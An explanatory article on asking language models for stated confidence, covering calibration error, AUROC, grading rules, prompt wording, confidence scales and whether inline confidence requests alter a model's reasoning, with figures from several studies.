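# Asking language models how confident they are: separate elicitation calls, calibration error and AUROC

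## What is a stated confidence, and when is it right?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and uses those probabilities to choose one. A user who asks the model a question can also ask how likely its answer is to be correct. The number the model writes in reply is its stated confidence, which much of the literature calls "verbalized confidence". If the number is reliable, a user can decide which answers to check by hand, and an automatic system can pass doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model.

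Suppose a model is asked "Who was the third president of the United States?" It answers "Thomas Jefferson" and, when asked for a probability, writes 80%. The answer is correct, but one answer can't show whether the 80% was right. A wrong answer, such as James Monroe, wouldn't have refuted the 80% either, since a claim of 80% allows for one miss in five. We can test the model's stated confidence by asking it many questions, collecting all the answers to which it attached 80%, and checking whether about 80% of them are correct. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the ideal in the same way.

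Write $C$ for the stated confidence and $Y$ for the correctness label, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

for every value $c$ that it states. A model whose answers at 80% turn out correct only 60% of the time is overconfident at that value; one that gets 95% of them right is underconfident. With a finite pile of answers, evaluators usually group similar confidences together and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE), where 0 is perfect.

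Calibration in this sense is a property of a model on a particular set of questions, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete without naming the questions. Suppose a model gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, half of them to easy questions that it always gets right and half to hard ones that it gets right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole set but off by 20 points on either half. Real models vary at least this much. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE for the stated confidence of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, of 0.012 on the school arithmetic of GSM8K and 0.359 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. These figures compare confidence with how often the model can solve a question, rather than with whether one particular response is correct, but they show the same dependence on the question set.

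### Calibration without discrimination

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right, and states 70% confidence every time. It meets the formal condition exactly, since 70% of its answers at 70% are correct, but its stated confidence doesn't help a user find the 300 wrong answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this case in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* to explain why they do not rely on ECE alone. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives a more extreme example, a system that achieves perfect ECE by guessing between two options at random and always stating 50%.

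A constant confidence lacks discrimination, the tendency of correct answers to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A model can also discriminate without being calibrated. If it states 20% for each correct answer and 10% for each wrong one, it ranks them perfectly, but 20% is far too low for answers that are always correct. This failure is much easier to live with than poor discrimination, because anyone with a few hundred graded answers can learn to read 20% as "correct". A standard repair is isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve that maps stated confidence to observed accuracy. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, this step cut the ECE of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct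 on SimpleQA from 0.380 to 0.014. But a non-decreasing curve cannot move a correct answer above a wrong one that outranked it. Nearly all of the drop in ECE comes from relabelling the stated numbers, and relabelling cannot separate correct from wrong answers when a model always states 70%.

Stated confidence can behave much like the constant forecaster in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three confidence signals on 842 test questions, of which the models got about 28% right. After recalibration, stated confidence clustered near that base rate, and in nine of the ten experimental cells it never rose above 0.50. This kept its ECE low. Another signal, behavioral consensus, had a worse ECE (about 0.07) but twice the resolution, which measures how far accuracy at different confidence levels departs from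 the overall average. It also had the lowest Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness label, which penalizes both poor calibration and low resolution. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore have favored stated confidence, the less useful signal.

### Who decides what is correct

All of these scores compare confidence with a label that marks each answer correct or incorrect. A program can assign that label with little dispute for arithmetic, or for code that either passes its tests or fails them, but free text is harder to grade. If the reference answer is "Thomas Jefferson" and the model writes "Jefferson", exact match marks it wrong. A containment rule accepts an answer if either string contains the other, so it accepts "Jefferson", but it also accepts "either Thomas Jefferson or James Monroe". The third common option is to ask another language model whether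 the two strings mean the same thing. Tian and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because exact match was rejecting too many good answers.

The rule for grading answers can change how well calibrated a model appears. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers and stated confidences of five open models fixed and changed only the rule. Going from containment to exact match lowered accuracy by 0.106 on average over three question sets. Stated confidence was above accuracy for every model on every set, so the stricter rule made all the models look more overconfident. In a comparison with a second confidence score that was mostly below accuracy, the gap in ECE moved by 0.181, always in favor of the second score, while the gap in AUROC moved by only 0.033. A uniformly stricter rule lowers accuracy, which calibration depends on directly, but may leave the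 ranking of answers much the same.

Ranking has its own weakness, which is grading error. If a grader flips each label at random with probability $p$, then, as Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, the AUROC one measures is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1 - 2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p.$$

If one label in ten is wrong at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Random errors move every method's score towards 0.5 but, given enough data, don't change the ranking. Errors correlated with the confidence score are worse because they can make a bad method score higher. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found an example in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Many grading rules that count overlapping words favor short answers, and many confidence scores are also higher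 for short answers. This shared bias makes the confidence scores look better at predicting correctness than they are. Under such rules, answer length alone predicted correctness about as well as serious methods, but it came last when language models did the grading.

Santilli and colleagues also had four people grade each of 450 responses, and the model graders agreed with them best. That is a decent reason to use a model grader, with some care. Its grades may change with the wording of its prompt or from one run to the next, and Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the resulting scatter in performance estimates can reach a standard deviation of 0.04 with a single grader. Averaging the scores from four varied graders roughly halves it. It is also unwise to use one model for both the confidence and the grade, because its errors in the two roles may coincide. The grading rule should be fixed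 before anyone looks at the results. When Ielanskyi and colleagues deliberately picked the most favorable rule for each method, the share of cases in which perplexity (a score built from token probabilities) ranked among the top three rose from 12.5% to 44.4%.

### Other sources of confidence

Besides asking a model for its confidence, one can compute a token confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Kim and Kang use the geometric mean of these probabilities, $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_L)^{1/L}$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, so that long answers do not score lower just because they are long. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. These are probabilities of a particular wording, so a model that is sure of a fact but could phrase it in ten ways may give each phrasing a low probability. Conversely, a false sentence can get a high token confidence if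 each word follows naturally from the one before, as in Xiong and colleagues' example, "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows." Token confidence also depends on the text that precedes the answer. For identical answers, Kim and Kang found a mean token confidence of 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it.

P(True) is a hybrid of asking and reading off probabilities. The evaluator shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability that the model assigns to "True". Sample agreement ignores both tokens and self-assessment: put the same question $M$ times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how many of the new answers match the original one:

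$$C_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{\text{answer}_i = \text{original answer}\}.$$

Seven matches in ten give a confidence of 0.7. The method requires $M$ extra runs and a separate rule for deciding when two answers are the same. It assigns a confidence of 1 when the model makes the same mistake every time.

Stated confidence has the advantage of requiring only text. Xiong and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both gave this as a reason for studying it in 2023, when widely used commercial models did not return token probabilities to outside users. The advantage remains wherever a provider returns only text, because P(True) and token confidence can then only be approximated crudely, for example by asking "true or false?" ten times and counting the replies, as Tian and colleagues did. Stated confidence also takes little compute, and it is meant to reflect confidence in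 the claim rather than in its phrasing.

Stated confidence is a better signal than P(True) in some cases and a worse one in others. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* reports an ECE on TriviaQA of 0.322 for stated confidence and 0.099 for P(True). On GSM8K, stated confidence has the lower error, at 0.014 against 0.248. Any such comparison must also follow what Kim and Kang call the alignment rule, which requires both scores and the correctness label to refer to the same answer. Comparing the token probability of the reference answer with the model's stated confidence in its own answer, for example, would break this rule.

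### Where the practice comes from

Gwern Branwen got GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to state its uncertainty on simple trivia questions by putting examples in the prompt. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) made the first systematic attempt in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They trained GPT-3 further on about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer (right or wrong) and a confidence equal to the model's success rate on that type of problem. In one of their illustrations, the question is 952 − 55, the answer is 897 and the confidence is 61%.

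They then tested the model on unfamiliar problems, and the skill carried over unevenly. On questions with several valid answers, such as naming a prime below some number, the mean squared error of its stated confidence was 0.220, compared with 0.374 for token confidence and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, the error was 0.155, no better than the constant guess (0.153) and worse than token confidence (0.104).

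A few months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. With twenty worked examples, it became reasonably calibrated, and answers to which the largest model assigned a P(True) above 50% were correct far more often than its answers overall. The examples mainly improved calibration and helped less with discrimination. P(True) also improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt first listed several alternative answers from the same model.

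Most of the models in these two studies had gone through far less training than those people use today, and the later stages bear on confidence:

- Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text.
- Instruction tuning trains it further on examples of requests with good responses.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the responses that human raters prefer.
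- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that an automatic check finds correct.

A checkpoint is a saved version of the model from any point in this sequence. Pretraining pushes token probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, which favors calibration. RLHF instead encourages a model to concentrate probability on the preferred answer, as Tian and colleagues explain. Kadavath and colleagues saw this effect in a quick test of an RLHF model, whose probabilities looked badly miscalibrated until one uniform rescaling mostly corrected them. In plain RLVR, the reward is the correctness label itself, so a wrong answer given with 95% confidence receives the same reward as one given with 30%.

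GPT-3 needed either further training or many examples in its prompt before its stated confidence was very useful. Lin and colleagues found that with 50 examples and no further training, it was almost as well calibrated as the version they had trained. Current models state a confidence when simply asked, but most of the values they give are high. Wang and colleagues drew ten responses per question from three recent open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the right ones.

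## How is a model asked for a number?

An evaluator gets a stated confidence by adding a request to the prompt. The simplest kind asks for a guess plus a probability:

> Answer the question as briefly as you can. Then give the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that your answer is correct.

For the question about the third president, a model might write "Thomas Jefferson" and "0.9". A top-k request asks for several candidate answers:

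> Give your four best guesses and, for each one, the probability that it is correct.

The reply might put Jefferson at 0.8, Madison at 0.1, Monroe at 0.05 and Adams at 0.03. The evaluator takes the guess with the highest probability as the model's answer and that probability as its stated confidence. A labelled scale uses words instead of numbers:

> Say how likely your answer is to be correct. Choose one: almost no chance, unlikely, about even, likely, almost certain.

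The evaluator then converts the label with a fixed table, for example "likely" to 0.7.

### One guess or several

In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared all three kinds of request on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. In a one-stage prompt, the model gave its answer and the probability in one reply. In a two-stage prompt, which they tried only on GPT-3.5, the model first gave its answer alone, then gave the probability in reply to a second message in the same conversation.

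For comparison, they estimated the model's own probabilities by sampling ten answers per question. The "label probability" in the table below is the share of those samples that gave the most common answer. The well-known result that stated confidence beats the model's own probabilities therefore depends on rough estimates of those probabilities.

Besides ECE, the paper reported a score called AUC, which is not AUROC. It is the area under a curve that plots accuracy on the most confident 10% of answers, the most confident 20%, and so on up to all of them. AUC rewards good ranking, but it also rises with overall accuracy, so a value below 0.5 on a hard question set does not mean that the ranking is worse than chance.

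These were the scores for GPT-3.5:

| Method | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUC | SciQ ECE | SciQ AUC | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.140 | 0.869 | 0.256 | 0.752 | 0.451 | 0.418 |
| P(True), sampled | 0.164 | 0.826 | 0.312 | 0.677 | 0.470 | 0.384 |
| One-stage, 1 guess | 0.068 | 0.879 | 0.234 | 0.744 | 0.389 | 0.545 |
| One-stage, 2 guesses | 0.050 | 0.894 | 0.132 | 0.766 | 0.361 | 0.485 |
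| One-stage, 4 guesses | 0.054 | 0.896 | 0.065 | 0.763 | 0.203 | 0.455 |
| Two-stage, 1 guess | 0.131 | 0.855 | 0.340 | 0.677 | 0.431 | 0.483 |
| Two-stage, 2 guesses | 0.047 | 0.887 | 0.169 | 0.768 | 0.395 | 0.517 |
| Two-stage, 4 guesses | 0.050 | 0.861 | 0.130 | 0.729 | 0.270 | 0.463 |
| Labels, survey values | 0.062 | 0.884 | 0.166 | 0.703 | 0.306 | 0.503 |
| Labels, fitted values | 0.058 | 0.878 | 0.064 | 0.674 | 0.125 | 0.492 |

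The one-stage request for a single guess had a lower ECE than label probability on every set, though only slightly on SciQ. Asking for four guesses lowered the ECE on SciQ much more, from 0.234 to 0.065. Tian and colleagues link this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. But the AUC hardly changed on SciQ and fell on TruthfulQA. The model seems mainly to have moved probability from its first guess to the others, which corrects overconfidence but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

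With a single guess, the two-stage prompt did worse than the one-stage prompt on all three datasets by both scores. With two or four guesses, it had a marginally lower ECE on TriviaQA and a higher ECE on the other two. This is weak evidence against separate requests because it comes from one model, and the two prompts could produce different answers, so the scores may partly reflect differences in accuracy. Having the model explain its reasoning first made no consistent difference to calibration.

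The other models mostly followed the same pattern when asked for one guess in one stage. GPT-4's stated confidence had ECEs of 0.024, 0.201 and 0.350 on the three sets, against 0.078, 0.219 and 0.445 for label probability. Claude 1 was the clearest exception. Its stated confidence had a higher ECE than label probability on SciQ and TruthfulQA, and a lower AUC on all three sets. Llama-2-70B-Chat's had a lower ECE than label probability on all three sets, but also a lower AUC on TriviaQA and SciQ.

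Later work has not upheld the advantage of stated confidence over the model's own probabilities. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, ranging from GPT-4o to the small open model OLMo-2-7B, on 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. Stated confidence, requested after the answer, did worst on both measures. Its average ECE was 0.384, compared with 0.280 for token confidence and 0.256 for P(True), and its AUROC was 0.629, compared with 0.729 and 0.774. The models and baselines differ from those used in 2023, and only two of the four question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ, are the same, so it is hard to say which change reversed the order.

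### Combining several replies

Xiong and colleagues also tested models from 2023 and earlier. They split the task into three choices: how to word the prompt, how to draw several replies to the same question, and how to combine them. Their basic prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in one reply. Across eight question sets covering arithmetic, common sense, law and other subjects, the average ECE ranged from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4, and the average AUROC from 0.513 to 0.627. The stated confidences were mostly multiples of five between 80 and 100, whether or not the answer was right.

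They then tried four other prompts:

- a request to reason step by step before answering;
- a multi-step prompt that asks for a confidence in each step and multiplies them;
- the top-k request;
- self-probing, which shows the question and the answer in a fresh session and asks how likely the answer is to be correct.

Top-k did best on GPT-3.5 and self-probing was the most consistent on GPT-4, but no prompt was best in every case. Multi-step confidence is the product of the confidences in each step, so it falls as the solution gets longer. For example, five steps at 95% each give 77%.

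Much of the apparent gain in calibration came from better answers. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was therefore low, at 0.064, but its stated confidence was no help in identifying the wrong answers. The prompt format could also lower accuracy. GPT-3.5 solved 80.3% of these problems when it reasoned first and 22.8% under the top-k prompt, which left no room for reasoning.

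Drawing several replies helped more with discrimination. Xiong and colleagues repeated the same prompt with some randomness, paraphrased the question, or added a misleading hint to see whether the model would abandon its answer. With GPT-3.5, repeating the prompt five times and counting how many replies agreed raised the average AUROC over five question sets from 0.564 to 0.730, and the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.548 to 0.927.

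A count of agreement ignores the confidences stated in the replies. The "Avg-Conf" rule uses them as weights:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{\text{answer}_i = \text{chosen answer}\}\, C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} C_i}.$$

If three replies give one answer at 90% and two give another at 60%, weighting by confidence gives the first answer 270/390, or 69%, while a plain count gives it 60%. Another rule, Pair-Rank, ignores the stated numbers and uses only the order in which the model lists its top-k guesses. It finds the answer probabilities that best explain those orders across all the replies. On GPT-4, Pair-Rank had an average ECE of 0.069, against 0.120 for counting, while all three rules had an average AUROC between 0.66 and 0.68. Xiong and colleagues recommended top-k prompts with repeated sampling and either confidence weighting or Pair-Rank. This takes five calls per question in their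 setting.

The confidence a recent model states in a single reply is a better signal than it was in 2023. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for an answer and a confidence together on questions from GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Average AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 and ECE from 0.08 to 0.17. Nearly all the models tested by Xiong and colleagues were close to chance, but the two studies used different mixes of questions, so the figures do not measure the improvement exactly.

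### What the scale changes

Models' answers still cluster on a few numbers, even though their scores have improved. Dai and Wang found that, on the 0–100 scale, each model's three most frequent values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its replies. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available integers. GPT-5.2 most often wrote 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 in 68.4% of cases.

This limits what anyone can learn from the numbers, however many questions they ask. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100, it was right about 79% of the time. The wrong answers at 100 make up roughly 14% of all its answers, and since it got 22% wrong overall, about two thirds of its errors carried the highest possible confidence. No cut-off can separate these errors from the correct answers at 100. The same is true of any correct and wrong answer that share a value, and AUROC counts each such pair as half. A plot of accuracy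 against confidence has only a few points with many answers, and most of the range is empty or nearly so. Small changes in a model's certainty may also go unseen, because it keeps writing 95 until it switches to 90.

A natural remedy is a different scale. Dai and Wang asked for integers from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, with the lowest value defined as "no confidence" and the highest as "absolute certainty". They scored each scale with meta-d′, a measure from the psychology of perception. It divides the replies at a cut-off and compares the share $H$ of correct answers above it with the share $F$ of wrong answers above it:

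$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If confidence carries no information, $H$ equals $F$ and the result is 0. Dividing by a related measure, d′, gives an efficiency that is meant to allow for differences in task difficulty.

The 0–20 scale did best on average and beat 0–100 by a small margin for every model. Efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick, while accuracy stayed about the same. The 0–5 scale did worst. The scoring may partly explain this, since the cut-offs were at 0.9 and 0.95 of the range on every scale. Only a 5 is above both cut-offs on the 0–5 scale, and only a 10 on the 0–10 scale, so a model that writes 9 for its good answers and 8 for its bad ones gets no credit. The comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 is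 fairer, because 19 and 95 fall at the same point in the range.

Changing the ends of the range worked less well. When Dai and Wang raised the lower bound from 0 to 60, models kept writing values near the top instead of spreading their answers over the new range. To compare scales, Dai and Wang convert a reply $c$ on a scale from $l$ to $u$ into $(c-l)/(u-l)$. A habitual answer of 90 becomes 0.90 on the 0–100 scale but 0.75 on the 60–100 scale, even though the model's behavior may not have changed. Models also still tended to give round numbers on unusual ranges such as 0–73.

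On a labelled scale, the model picks a label and the evaluator decides what number it stands for. Tian and colleagues tried two ways of assigning these numbers. One used a survey in which 123 people on social media said what probability they attached to phrases such as "highly likely". The other gave each label a value equal to the model's actual accuracy when using it on separate questions. For GPT-3.5 on SciQ, the accuracy-based values lowered the ECE from 0.166 to 0.064, but also lowered the AUC from 0.703 to 0.674. The improvement in calibration comes from the conversion table, so a new set of questions may need a new table.

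*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) asked two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, how confident they were in each word of a translation. The models replied with a number from 0 to 1 or with one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain", which the evaluators spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with numbers, labels cut the average ECE from 0.26 to 0.12 for Aya23 and from 0.24 to 0.09 for Llama3-70B. Labels did not reliably help to find errors. The F1 score, which rewards catching wrong words without flagging correct ones, rose from 0.16 to 0.17 for Llama3-70B and fell from 0.13 to 0.10 for Aya23. Most translated words were correct and Llama3-70B's confidence tended to be too low, so converting "very certain" to exactly 1 would improve calibration almost by itself.

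Converting labels to numbers can also add calibration error. Suppose an evaluator offers ten labels, each covering ten percentage points, and maps each to its midpoint. The highest confidence a model can express is then 95%. If the model is right 99% of the time when it picks the top label, the mapping creates a gap of four percentage points between confidence and accuracy that the model could not have avoided.

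### What the wording changes

Even when the scale is fixed, the prompt's wording can change the numbers a lot or hardly at all. Xiong and colleagues told a version of GPT-3.5 that it was either "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT" and found little difference. The ECE was 0.274 in one case and 0.281 in the other, and the AUROC was 0.568 and 0.595.

A direct instruction about confidence has more effect. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used five framings, from very cautious to very confident. The very cautious one told the model to "assign low confidence to most of your answers". On an object-counting task with the ordinary prompt, GPT-3.5 stated 100% confidence in answers that were right only half the time. With the very cautious prompt, answers given 100% confidence were right about 90% of the time, and those given 10% were right about 10% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report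 a 29% gain in AUROC and a 16% fall in ECE from this change alone. The AUROC gain matters more, because lowering every number uniformly would not have changed the ranking. However, these results cover only one model on one task.

Their full method asks each question under all five framings and pools the replies:

$$C = \mu \times \kappa_{\text{ans}} \times \frac{1}{1 + \sigma/\mu},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five confidences and $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ is the share of replies that give the most common answer. Confidences of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.18. If four of the five answers agree, the pooled confidence is 0.52.

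None of the factors that multiply the mean can exceed 1, so pooling can lower it but never raise it, which suits overconfident models. Over seven question sets, average ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.207 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.233 to 0.162 for GPT-4. But Llama 3's ECE on business ethics questions started lower, at 0.150, and rose to 0.265.

Some of SteerConf's gain comes from asking five times rather than from its framings. On five question sets with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.564 from a single reply, 0.730 from five repeats of the same prompt and 0.754 from SteerConf, so repetition accounts for most of the gain. For Llama 3 the figures were 0.565, 0.652 and 0.745, which leaves about half for SteerConf's own additions. Some of that half may come from the pooling formula rather than the framings, since the plain repeats only counted agreeing answers.

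Xia and colleagues measured how much a model's stated confidence changes when the request is reworded without changing its meaning. They kept the answer fixed and sent seven versions of the confidence request. Some changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100%, 0 to 10), others replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two offered thirteen verbal labels, either as phrases or as lettered options. They converted every response to a 0–1 scale, took the standard deviation of the seven numbers for each question and averaged it over questions. Subtracting this average from 1 gives a robustness score, which is 1 when the wording makes no difference.

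Stated confidence had an average robustness score of 0.904, which corresponds to a typical spread of about ten percentage points. Random numbers scored 0.728. The best models, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, reached 0.949 and 0.945, while OLMo-2-7B, at 0.751, was barely steadier than the random baseline. But even GPT-4o's confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 on one question about a children's television series, depending on the request. Changing the scale or key word affected stated confidence less than switching to verbal labels did, and models of 32 billion parameters or fewer did particularly poorly with lettered options. When Xia and colleagues varied only the prompt for the answer and kept the confidence request the same, robustness rose to 0.968.

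A model that always writes 95 gets a perfect robustness score, so Xia and colleagues also measured how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Stated confidence averaged 0.065 on this test, below the 0.091 that random numbers score, while P(True) reached 0.229. For many of these models, the stated confidence hardly depended on which answer they were judging. Llama-3.3-70B (0.150) and GPT-4o (0.105) did better than the OLMo models, which all scored below 0.04.

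A ten-point spread is larger than many of the differences evaluators want to detect. Results from different prompts are therefore hard to compare, and papers should report the exact prompt with each figure. Testing two or three wordings on a sample of the questions shows how much the result depends on phrasing.

### From the reply to a usable number

A program usually has to extract the confidence from the model's text. The basic prompt of Xiong and colleagues produces replies such as "3, 85%" to an arithmetic question, and a program that takes the first number would record the answer, 3, as the confidence. Reasoning text can cause a similar error, because a model may write that it is 90% sure of one step before giving 60% for the whole answer. A fixed label before the final number, such as "Probability:", makes extraction more reliable, as does reading only the last labelled line.

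The program must also know the scale. A bare "1" may mean 1% or complete certainty, and "0.9" in reply to a request for a percentage probably means 90%, though it could mean 0.9%. The prompt can also introduce a mismatch. Xia and colleagues describe their "certainty" request as using a 0-to-1 scale, but the prompt they print asks for a number between 0 and 10. This may only be a misprint, but if models did receive that prompt, a reply of 9 would be valid on the 0-to-10 scale and out of range for a program expecting 0 to 1.

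The evaluator needs a rule for replies that fall outside the range. Dai and Wang count a reply as a violation if it misses the range by more than 5% of the scale's width, so on a 0–100 scale 106 is a violation but 104 is not. Moving out-of-range values to the nearest end of the scale keeps them in the data but can change their meaning. If a model answers 50 on a 60–100 scale, the 50 may mean "about even", but it is recorded as 60, which the scale defines as no confidence at all.

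Some replies contain no single number. The model may refuse, answer in words, give a range such as "80 to 90%", or reach its length limit before stating its confidence. Dropping these replies can bias the results because they aren't a random sample. Models are more likely to reach the limit on hard questions, which they also get wrong more often.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, but gives no usable confidence for 100 of its answers, 80 of which are wrong. The other 900 answers have an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 680/900, or 75.6%, so the model looks overconfident by 4.4 points. If it would also have stated 80% for the missing cases, the true gap is 10 points, because its accuracy on all 1,000 questions is 70%. Filling in 0% for every missing confidence lowers the average to 72%, and filling in 100% raises it to 82%, so the true gap is between 2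 and 12 points.

With every calibration score, the evaluator should report the share of confidence replies that were unusable and the accuracy of the corresponding answers. A second attempt can recover some of these replies, but the evaluator should fix the number of attempts in advance and report the share before and after retrying. Otherwise a model that needs five tries to produce a number looks the same as one that produces it on the first try.

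## Does asking for confidence in the same response change the reasoning?

A language model chooses each token on the basis of everything before it, including the prompt. If the prompt asks for a confidence, that request can influence every token of the response, even when the number comes last. Let $x$ be the question, $u$ the confidence request, $r$ the reasoning trace, $a$ the answer and $c$ the stated confidence. With an inline request, the probability of the whole response is

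$$p(r \mid x, u)\; p(a \mid x, u, r)\; p(c \mid x, u, r, a).$$

With a separate elicitation call, the request arrives after the answer, and the probability is

$$p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)\; p(c \mid x, r, a, u).$$

Here $u$ appears only in the last factor. The first two factors are the same as for a model that nobody asks about confidence, so asking does not change the model's accuracy, the length of its traces or the mistakes it makes. This follows from the order of the text, without an experiment. An inline request may also leave the reasoning unchanged, but we can only establish that by comparing responses with and without the request.

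This protection depends on three conditions. The first prompt must not mention confidence, because an opening instruction such as "you will later rate your answer" puts part of $u$ back into the first two factors. Each question also needs a fresh conversation, or the rating that follows the first question becomes part of the prompt for the second. Finally, the model must stay fixed, because training it on confidence changes the weights that also produce the reasoning.

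Asking people to rate their confidence can also change how well they do a task, an effect psychologists call reactivity. Asking for the rating after each answer doesn't fully solve this, because a person who has rated one answer expects to rate the next. The usual remedy is a control group that gives no ratings. A model is easier to study because an evaluator can ask it the same question with and without the confidence request, in separate runs that it doesn't remember.

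Asking for confidence in the same response could change the reasoning in several ways. It might prompt the model to check its work, which would help, or to choose a safer answer. It might also leave less room for reasoning, as the top-k prompt did for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, although the answer format caused the harm there, rather than the mention of confidence. If the prompt asks for the number first, a line such as "Confidence: 30" can also influence the answer that follows.

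A small influence is more likely to change something in a long reasoning trace than in a short answer. If asking for confidence changed one token choice in a thousand, independently at each token, a one-letter answer would almost never change, but a 2,000-token trace would contain at least one changed choice 86% of the time. Most of these changes would be harmless rewordings, but a test on one-letter answers is still weak evidence about the effect on long traces.

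### Removing the request

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, directly compared prompts with and without a confidence request on 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. Sixteen were base models, with pretraining only, and fourteen were instruction-tuned. The eight tasks all had fixed answer options and included judging whether a sentence is grammatical, spotting paraphrases, working out when an event could have happened, and answering questions from MMLU. The ordinary prompt asked for an option letter followed by a confidence from 0 to 10. The comparison prompt was identical except that it left out the confidence request.

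Accuracy in the table below is rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Token confidence is the average probability that the models gave to the option they chose.

| Models | Accuracy with request | Accuracy without | Token confidence with request | Token confidence without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, first prompt | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.569 | 0.617 |
| Base, second prompt | 0.413 | 0.405 | 0.596 | 0.617 |
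| Instruction-tuned | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.875 | 0.881 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. Asking for a confidence score lowered the base models' token confidence by about five points with one prompt and two with the other, but the instruction-tuned models showed no reliable change. The models gave the answer letter before the confidence score, so the score itself cannot explain the drop. The base models' prompts contained two worked examples, with confidence scores of 5 and 6 out of 10 in one version and 4 and 5 in the other. Those middling scores may have suggested doubt, so the examples may have caused the drop rather than the request itself.

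This is the best evidence that an inline request is harmless, but it covers only prompts that told the models to give no explanation, so there was no reasoning trace to disturb. The averages could also hide answers that changed in both directions. The test was not very precise either. For the second base prompt, the reported statistics imply that the true effect of the request could be anywhere from a loss of about two points to a gain of about four on the rescaled measure.

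The choice of prompt may also have favored a null result. Before the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried different example scores on three tasks and three model families, and found that the scores affected accuracy as well as confidence. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two example scores were close but not identical. They then chose scores that gave a good balance between accuracy and agreement with token confidence, so they had picked the request they later removed partly because models did well with it. A less carefully chosen request might lower accuracy more.

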